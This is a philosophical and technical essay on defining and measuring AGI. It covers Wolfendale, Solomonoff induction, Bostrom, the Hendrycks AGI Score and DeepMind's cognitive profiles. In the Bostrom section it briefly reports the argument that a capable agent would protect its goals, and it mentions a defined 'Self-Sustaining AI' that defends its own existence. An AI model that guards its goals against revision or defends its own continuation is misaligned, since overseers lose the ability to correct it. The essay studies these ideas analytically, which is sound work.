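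Other writers use "wisdom" differently. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems, uses "intelligence" to mean optimising within an accepted goal and "wisdom" to mean questioning whether the goal deserves to be optimised. Wolfendale would call such questioning autonomy.

### What decision theory takes as given

Decision theory is the standard mathematical account of instrumental reasoning. It represents how much an agent wants each possible outcome *o* as a number, the utility *u*(*o*), and recommends the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*). Decision theory takes these utilities as given, so it can show that a set of preferences is inconsistent but gives no reason to choose one consistent set over another.

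Wolfendale objects that people do choose their goals. In *The Revenge of Reason*, he retells a story from the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who was used to being the smartest person in the room until he struggled with a problem that a fellow student solved immediately. Gorard realised that he was not who he had thought he was. He no longer had to pursue pure mathematics just because people expected it of him, and could work on applied problems that interested him more.

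A decision theorist could describe this episode without saying that the student's goals changed. Suppose he gives success in pure mathematics a utility of 10, success in applied mathematics 4, and failure 0. He puts his chances of success at 50% and 90%, so pure mathematics has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 3.6. If the setback cuts his chance in pure mathematics to 20%, its expected utility falls to 2 and he should switch, even though he values each outcome as much as he did before.

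On Wolfendale's reading, the 10 changed when the student asked why he wanted that career and found no good answer. Wolfendale thinks people construct their selves by dealing with such conflicts and have no finished core to discover, so he rejects the alternative description, that the student had preferred applied mathematics all along and had only now noticed. The student changes career whichever description is right, so a tester who saw a machine drop one project for another would not know whether it had revised a goal, and would have to ask for its reasons.

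Wolfendale also objects to decision theory on the grounds that most human actions do not optimise for anything and that people's preferences are incomplete. He adds in *The Revenge of Reason* that the theory ignores the effort of choosing, since people have limited attention and a mass of trivial choices can keep them from asking how they want to live. These points show that decision theory is an incomplete account of practical reason, but they do not rule out a machine with a utility function that can revise its ends, because some other mechanism in the machine might change the function.

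### Can a search over all programs find a new concept?

Wolfendale makes a parallel argument about theoretical reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis *h* and, on learning evidence *e*, replaces *P*(*h*) with *P*(*h* | *e*) = *P*(*e* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*e*). This changes how strongly she believes each hypothesis but does not give her new ones. Before Einstein, for example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. A Bayesian astronomer could have moved her confidence from a measurement error to an unseen planet, but not to general relativity, because it was not among her hypotheses.

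The argument comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that Bayesian updating cannot generate novel guesses and can at best choose among existing ones. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes changing the set of hypotheses from updating within it. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion, that updating alone does not explain how a learner acquires a concept. A larger system could construct new hypotheses by some other means and then use Bayes's rule to assess them.

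Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, tries to avoid the problem by including every hypothesis from the start. It represents all observations as a string of ones and zeros and considers every program that could produce such a string. It discards the programs whose output does not match the observations so far and gives each remaining program a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the programs that output a one next with the total weight of those that output a zero.

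Suppose the string so far is 010101. A program that repeats 01 forever predicts 0 next, while one that prints 010101 and then only ones predicts 1. If the first program is 10 bits long and the second is 15, the first has 32 times the weight of the second.

No computer could carry out the full procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and, as Alan Turing showed, no general way to identify in advance those that will never return a result. Its proponents treat it as an ideal that intelligence approximates. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that the procedure's class of hypotheses includes those nobody has yet thought of or named. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the class covers essentially any conceivable natural environment. If general relativity makes computable predictions, the class already contains a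 program that makes the same predictions, and enough data will favour that program over Newtonian rivals.

Wolfendale replies that such a program is not a theory, because it predicts the whole string at once and nobody can break it down into predictions about recognisable things such as water, proteins or planets. In his view, Solomonoff induction uses no concepts.

This underestimates what the ideal predictor could do. If its string included conversations in which physicists explain their theories, it would have to reproduce their inferences to predict their answers to new questions, including which claims support or exclude others. By Brandom's standard, that is much of what grasping a concept requires. A short program for such a string would probably also reuse some component wherever gravity came up, and this component might work much like a concept.

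But the argument is stronger against systems that could actually exist. A finite system cannot try every program, so it has to decide where to look, and much of what people call inventing a concept is making that choice. The ideal offers limited guidance on this. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that different computable approximations to the ideal do not always converge. The set of all programs contains the new concepts, just as the set of all possible texts contains Einstein's papers, but a real reasoner still has to find them. Whether machines can do this is an empirical question, and the mathematics that AI systems discovered during 2026 is relevant evidence.

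### Reasoning at human level without being a person

Wolfendale holds that neither wisdom nor creativity entails autonomy. Some of his opponents, including John Haugeland and John Vervaeke, argue that rules cannot govern every change in the rules of thinking, because the governing rules would need further rules, and so on without end. They conclude that free thought depends on free action. Wolfendale objects that they do not explain how free choices come about, and he holds instead that free action depends on free thought.

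Suppose a drug company sets a research system to find antibiotics. The system reframes the problem when it gets stuck, invents a new concept of how bacteria resist drugs, and designs better experiments than any chemist, but it never asks whether it should be doing this work. On Wolfendale's account, it could be as wise and creative as any human and still not be a person.

Wisdom and autonomy are less cleanly separated than this suggests, because Wolfendale also says that a wise thinker can reconsider what is at stake in a problem. The research system might work out that the company really wants fewer deaths from infection, and that vaccines would achieve more than antibiotics. It would then have questioned its assigned goal, but only in light of a broader one. Wisdom stays separate from autonomy only if this questioning stops at some goal, and in describing wisdom, Wolfendale does not say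 where it would stop.

The research system, like the medical system that always serves a hospital's aim, lacks full practical cognition, so it does not meet a definition of AGI that requires it. An AGI that did meet this definition would be a person, with moral worth and moral responsibility. Georgie Newson reads Wolfendale this way in *Artificial reason* (Radical Philosophy, 2026) and takes him to hold that an AGI would be as autonomous as any human. Deutsch accepts the moral consequence. He writes that a true AGI could learn to win at chess and then choose not to. Trying to make one that could not help playing would, in his view, be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose his own path.

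The research system would qualify as AGI under most working definitions because, as *Architectural Wisdom* notes, they concern capability and leave goals open. The fuller definition is still usable because it sets its minimum at the human level, and people seldom question their deepest goals.

This ability would be hard to test for, however. Deutsch compares a test of disobedience to a school exam in it, where a pupil who disobeys as required is really obeying. He concludes that developers must give up training an AGI towards a testable objective. But the paradox arises only if the tester specifies which disobedient act she wants. She could instead give the system projects that turn out to conflict, and judge how well it justifies which ones it keeps and which it gives up.

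Newson also asks whether Wolfendale's autonomous agent is as free as it seems. Wolfendale argues that people should care about promoting freedom whatever they want, and Newson objects that this gives them a fixed final goal after all, the endless revision of goals. The objection counts more against Wolfendale's ethics than against his account of the capacity to revise one's goals, because a person can have that capacity without having a duty to promote revision everywhere.

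### Bostrom: high intelligence with any goal

The research system's fixed goal is consistent with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make paperclips.

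Bostrom's view conflicts with Wolfendale's less than it appears to. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which he distinguishes from more demanding notions of rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. Bostrom grants that this may be irrational, but the man could still plan superbly. Similarly, the paperclip maker could be superintelligent in this sense but still fall short of human-level practical cognition, because it is worse than an ordinary person at assessing ends.

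Bostrom and Wolfendale disagree about what a very capable agent would do with its goals. Bostrom argues that it would usually protect them, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and a person might decide to have a child while expecting to value the child in ways she does not yet. Wolfendale replies that the argument assumes an agent that maximises utility. An agent with many conflicting projects has no single goal to protect, and may need to revise some of those projects to act at all. Wolfendale's argument shows that such agents are possible, but not that developers will build them.

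*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the thesis on different grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so evolved intelligence already contains values and scenarios like the paperclip maker are unrealistic. Bostrom's claim, however, is about which agents are possible. He expects intelligent aliens to have the motives typical of evolved creatures but thinks an artificial mind need not share them.

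Bostrom also gives a good reason to sometimes prefer the narrower notion. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know how well it plans, whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational. A system that failed the demanding definition of AGI could still be more powerful than any system that met it.

### Hanna: only a living organism can reason

In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, the philosopher Robert Hanna denies that any machine could be intelligent. He counts consciousness, caring, free will and practical agency as parts of intelligence, and identifies human intelligence with the form of a whole living human animal in its surroundings. He says that looking for it in the brain alone is like looking for a university in its administration building. He also gives ten reasons why no digital system could match Immanuel Kant.

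Several of Hanna's reasons assume what he needs to prove. He says, for instance, that a machine could not be conscious because only animals can be. He also says that Kant could pretend to be a machine but a machine could not, since nothing can pretend to be what it already is. By the same reasoning, no human can pretend to be human, and this is not a defect in human intelligence. Hanna also argues that every digital system depends on a social and semantic framework that it cannot supply for itself, but a child does not supply her own language either.

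In 2021, Wolfendale answered similar views by separating conditions that enable thought from constraints that limit it. The distance between a person's ears helps her locate sounds, but it does not follow that every thinker needs ears. His favourite example is a theorem of the mathematician Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing. No physical sphere could do this, and at first nobody could picture how it would happen. Several mathematicians eventually found a way, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. People with different senses can evidently think about the same abstract object. But these mathematicians all had living human bodies, so the example weakens Hanna's view without refuting it.

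Hanna's point about caring is harder to dismiss, because an agent to which nothing mattered would have no basis for choosing ends. Wolfendale partly agrees, saying that a person needs some influence from biology or society to have any reasons. He does not say what would replace that influence in a machine. Training might supply starting motives, as upbringing does, but it is unclear whether the machine would care about them in Hanna's sense, which includes feeling.

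Newson thinks Wolfendale distinguishes too sharply between rational beings and everything else. Wolfendale compares language models to trained parrots even though the models use language, so he cannot rely on speech to tell which systems are rational. This weakens his case for excluding other animals. Newson suggests that evolution may have produced many kinds of reasoner with different degrees of autonomy. That would suit a definition with a human-level minimum, which needs autonomy to come in degrees.

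## Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult

Negarestani and Wolfendale describe what a mind must be able to do, but neither offers a test for machines. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from tests that psychologists already give to people. They define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of skill respectively. A system receives an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means it is an AGI.

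Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the definition is based on.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

That theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of the observation that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this pattern.

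In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *i* is λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *e*ᵢ covers everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to *g*, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is λᵢλⱼ. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

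One factor cannot explain all the correlations between tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on *g* predict, so researchers add factors that only similar tests share. A century of such analyses produced a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to psychologists who dispute it.

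Psychologists found these factors by comparing many people, not by examining how any one person thinks. A factor therefore describes how people differ and need not correspond to a separate part of the mind.

### Giving human tests to a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and weighted each at 10% to favour breadth. Within each domain, they awarded points for narrower abilities.

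Inductive reasoning, for example, is worth 4 points, and they test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to find the rule behind the grid to complete it. The system takes the test once with the puzzles as pictures and once with them described in words. Each time, it gets 1 point for reaching the human median, or 2 points for reaching the 90th percentile.

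In a test of long-term memory, the system reads a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots, then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In a new session, the tester asks about the main events and the characters' motives. The system doesn't have to repeat any sentences exactly.

Other requirements come from schools or AI research. To get full marks for science, a system must earn the top grade in two of the three sciences on the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take. To earn any points for avoiding made-up facts, it must have an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a benchmark for language models.

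Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a single fixed dataset, and they treat test results as evidence of whether a system can do those tasks. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The authors scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

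| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store anything new for the long term, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. GPT-5 can work with a long document while it is in the context window (the text the model can process at one time), but it loses the content when the session ends.

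Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses long contexts to make up for missing memory, or search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. But suppose a system takes notes on a story and looks them up two days later to answer questions about it. On Negarestani's idea of functional mirroring, the notes should count as memory, because the system does what human memory does. The test instructions forbid external tools such as internet search, but leave it unclear whether a system's own notes are an external tool.

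These scores are now old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project page still listed only the same two models. At least one of GPT-5's zeros is probably out of date. It scored zero on adaptation, the ability to discover an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra did well on that benchmark. But good results on separate benchmarks are not enough to calculate an AGI Score, since someone would still have to run the memory, hearing and speed tests.

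In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe AI as already halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident.

### Adding up the domains

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage. Its AGI Score is (9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90 out of 100. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, it would be (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

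Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing its cognitive profile, meaning its result on each ability, alongside the overall score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean, M_p = ((*s*₁^p + … + *s*₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p), where each *s* is a domain score. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. M_p is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

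For the system with nine perfect domains, M_p is 90 at *p* = 1, 81 at *p* = 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or less. The average is about 36. Fourati gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24, using an earlier version of the domain scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, even though it scores zero in one domain, because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31, and using one billionth would give about 8. The choice of replacement value has nothing to do with GPT-5's abilities. Averaging over *p* reduces this problem but does not remove it.

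Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because the percentage of hard puzzles a model solves and an average over ten domains are on different scales. Harder puzzles would have lowered the percentage without changing the average.

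Fourati has a better argument, based on bottlenecks. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory, so a failure in either limits what a system can do with its other abilities. But this isn't equally true of all ten domains. An adult who has been deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, and her geometric mean would fall sharply, yet she can reason as well as a hearing adult. Because the formula treats every domain alike, she would score about the same as someone who can hear but forgets everything overnight.

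The example also counts against the definition itself. She could not score 100% under any of these formulas, so a machine with exactly her abilities would not count as an AGI. But hearing seems to be something humans happen to have rather than something any mind needs, and Negarestani wanted to separate the two.

The choice of formula doesn't affect which systems qualify, because no domain score can exceed 100 and so each of these means equals 100 only when all ten domains do. It does matter for claims about progress, such as being halfway to AGI, and for thresholds below 100. A system could reach the 95% in Khoja's forecast with only half marks for memory storage.

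### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

The list of domains comes from research on people, and it may not suit machines. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, whereas people who do well at one usually do well at the other. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning tests predict how people will do on other tests but may not do so for AI. This is one reason they give reasoning no more weight than any other domain.

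Other researchers have looked for factors in the models themselves, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses this method, calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

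Earlier studies got different results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another analysis found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. None of these results resembles the human hierarchy of many broad abilities.

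A large general factor among models also does not show that each model has a general ability. If training on more text improved translation and chemistry through separate mechanisms, models with more training would be better at both, and the analysis would still produce a common factor. Size does seem to play a part, since in the study of 29 models the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

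*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that any general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*. It attributes the factor to causes such as correlations in the training data and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists the supposed causes without showing that they are the right ones.

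Factor analysis of models, however, cannot find an ability that all of them lack, because it works on differences between test-takers. If every model scores zero on long-term memory storage, those scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. The list of human abilities is useful because it includes memory storage, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues found the gap.

Even if the list of abilities is right, a test may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Most people who take Raven's matrices have seen few such puzzles and have to work out the rules. A language model may have trained on thousands of them, along with published answers and explanations, so a correct answer could be evidence of memorisation in the model but of reasoning in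 a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep their own matrices private and tell testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. These precautions work well against a model that has memorised particular answers, but less well against one that has learned the few rules that puzzle designers tend to use. To detect that kind of learning, a tester would have to invent new kinds of rule.

A wrong answer can mislead too. One item asks how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". An adult who got this wrong might be a poor reader, but GPT-4, which got no points for this kind of item, reads documents well enough to answer questions about them. It processes text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it doesn't receive the letters one by one.

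Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another. But they can test each ability on only a few kinds of task. For planning, they require at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, one about everyday scheduling and the other about stacking blocks. In people, skill at such tasks is probably some evidence of general planning ability. A tester would have to use other tasks to check whether the same is true of a model.

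### What the ten domains leave out

Theoretical cognition has a large share of the points: 20 for knowledge and mathematics, and 8 for deduction, induction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). Perception, memory and speed can serve theory or practice. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a computer pointer, and is the only ability on the list that is directly about deciding what to do.

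In one planning item, a traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants to spend 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest. A travel day counts for both cities. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and there are direct flights between London and each of the other cities, but none between Reykjavik and Bucharest. The solution is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10. This is instrumental reasoning, because the traveller has already decided where she wants to go and for how long.

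A few other items are partly practical. In one, the system must list as many ways as possible to get a reluctant child to school. In another, it must still follow a user's style preferences a week later. In each case someone else has set the goal. One question about morality is whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun. This is a factual question about how people react, so a system could answer it correctly without being able to assess any goal of its own.

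The antibiotics system in the discussion of Wolfendale, which does its work without evaluating whether it should, could therefore score 100% if it also had the required memory and senses. Someone who thinks that practical cognition includes choosing ends should regard the AGI Score as covering only part of the definition. An instrumentalist would find less missing but might still want to see the system act. A system that can write a travel plan may be unable to book the flights, notice a cancellation and arrange something else. Some of the memory tests span a week, but they only require the system to remember things, not to work towards a goal.

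Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They also define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Replacement AI" can do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Long-term independent action therefore belongs largely to their definition of Self-Sustaining AI, not AGI. Their list of limitations does not mention the choice of ends.

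Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the human standard. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, is great at chess only compared with other humans. They conclude that a definition based on human abilities is inconsistent when it claims to define general intelligence, and needlessly narrow as a goal.

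The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, and a system that met their definition would be just as capable if it were called that instead of AGI. The charge of narrowness is stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. The ten domains include the storage of new information, but adapting to a changing rule counts for only 1 point. Two systems could both score 100% even if one needed a week to learn an unfamiliar job and the other needed a year.

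## Google DeepMind's cognitive profile: which humans set the level

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with "a well-educated adult", but they often set the pass mark themselves instead of finding out how such adults perform. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. In March 2026 they proposed giving the same tests to machines and a large sample of people, then reporting where each machine's score falls among the human scores.

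Google DeepMind's proposal builds on Levels of AGI, a framework its researchers presented in 2023. That framework grades systems separately on how broad their abilities are and how well they perform. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI because its ability is narrow.

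The word "skilled" makes a large difference. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean, so a very poor translation program would beat most people but lose to most translators. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the "Competent" grade as its definition of AGI, but describes it simply as median human level on most cognitive tasks.

### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic ones. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any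 of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

The faculties describe what a system can do and don't specify how, much like Negarestani's functional mirroring. Memory, for example, is the ability to keep track of information over time by any mechanism. This suggests a system's own notes could count as memory, which the instructions for the AGI Score left unclear. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this causes problems in some tests, since a system that looks up a historical date online has not remembered it.

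Google DeepMind also notes that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. This is a more sensible position on deafness than the AGI Score's, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how a missing sense should affect the perception score.

Google DeepMind's profile covers more of practical cognition than the AGI Score does. Its executive functions include setting goals, keeping to them and resolving conflicts between them. Its social cognition includes negotiation, persuasion and deception, which resemble the threats and plotting on Negarestani's list. But a system could set itself many goals to serve a purpose it never questions. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values as "propensities", to be studied separately, so even a perfect profile would not show that the system can judge which ends are worth pursuing.

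### Testing people and machines alike

Under the protocol, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and testers should keep them private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

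Burnell and colleagues illustrated this with three hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. They found that tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes a kind of game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then wrote that it had to finish what it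 had started, and it kept building. This is good evidence of inflexibility, because the model had identified the problem and still did not change its plan.

In the other kind of game, the player has to discover the strengths and weaknesses of creatures that fight. Some models did badly, while all five human testers found the games trivial. But five people are far too few for a baseline. Even if 45% of adults would fail a task, five randomly chosen adults would all pass it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The designer also warns that doing well at the games may not carry over to practical work.

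A profile can be built without a human sample. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates how much each task demands of 18 capabilities, on a scale with examples for each level. The levels are intended to range from what most adults can do (level 1) to what only a small minority can do (level 5), but the paper does not claim that they match fixed shares of the population. Such a scale can help an employer match a system to a job, but finding out whether the system is at human level still requires testing people.

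### One profile against three standards

Suppose testers compare an invented system with 1,000 people and get these results.

| Faculty | Share of the sample the system outperforms |
|---|---|
| Perception | 64% |
| Generation | 99.6% |
| Attention | 72% |
| Learning | 55% |
| Memory | 100% |
| Reasoning | 99.3% |
| Metacognition | 53% |
| Executive functions | 61% |
| Problem solving | 100% |
| Social cognition | 68% |

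The system reaches the median score in all ten faculties, the 99th percentile in only four, and the best score in the sample in only two, memory and problem solving. It is therefore an AGI if human level means the median, but falls well short if human level means either of the higher scores.

Burnell and colleagues do not choose one of these as the threshold for AGI. They expect a system above every median to do well in many real-world settings, and they say that one at the 99th percentile throughout could match almost anyone in the sample. They consider the maximum a somewhat stronger test but note that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested, so if it were the threshold, a system could lose its status as an AGI just because the testers recruited more people. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 people averages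 about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

The choice of people matters as much as the choice of percentile. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a broad sample of people who have the knowledge that real-world situations demand, which usually takes adulthood and schooling to develop. This compromise is reasonable for predicting how a system will do at work, but it is harder to justify as an account of the human mind, since people who left school at 14 also have general intelligence.

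A small change in the sample could reverse a close result. The invented system outperforms 53% of the sample on metacognition. If the testers sampled only university graduates, and graduates scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the same performance would beat only about 41% of them, putting the system below the median.

The baseline also needs a date. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human level rises as education and technology make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answers. Genewein and colleagues therefore set AGI at the median performance of individuals today. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the machine, which is fair when the tool is a calculator. If the tool is another AI model, the human baseline will rise whenever a better model comes out.

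### Few people are above every median

Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, the chance that a person was above the median in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a sample of 1,000 people would contain about one such person.

Human abilities are correlated, however. Suppose, as in the simplest version of Spearman's theory, that each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all ten faculties, and a specific part. If the two parts vary equally, any two scores correlate at 0.5. A person is above every median when her general part outweighs her worst specific weakness, which means it is larger than each of the ten specific parts with their signs reversed. If the parts are normally distributed, these eleven quantities are equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of being above every median is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

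If the correlations between faculties were 0.3, about 4% of people would be at or above the median in every faculty. That share would reach 50% only if each person had the same rank in every faculty. The composite faculties overlap with the basic ones, which should raise the correlations somewhat, but most people would probably still be below the median in at least one faculty.

The 99th percentile is far more demanding. If the ten faculties were independent, the chance of reaching it in all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰, so probably no living person would do it. With correlations of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

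Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median can match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but someone with a poor memory may still have better social skills than the system. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, a system exactly at every median would equal or surpass only about 9% of people in all ten. To equal or surpass half of people in all ten, a system at the same percentile in every faculty would need to be at about the 86th, or the 93rd if the faculties were independent.

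A definition that requires a system to be "at least equal to a human" can therefore mean two different things. If *h* is the median for each capacity, most humans fail the test. If the system only has to equal some actual person in every capacity, it could pass by matching the weakest person in the sample. Testers could avoid both problems by reporting the share of people whom the system equals or surpasses in every capacity, which they could calculate from the same data as long as each person took all the tests.

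The median standard is still useful to an employer who wants one system to fill many different jobs. People make up for their weaknesses by relying on others, but the employer would want that system to have no serious weakness. This is a standard for a versatile worker, however, and a person can be generally intelligent without meeting it.

### The objection that human level is undefined

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that no choice of sample would make "human-level" well defined. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine the results. Majumdar adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they do well mainly at tasks like those they grew up with and fail at large-scale arithmetic, which machines do easily.

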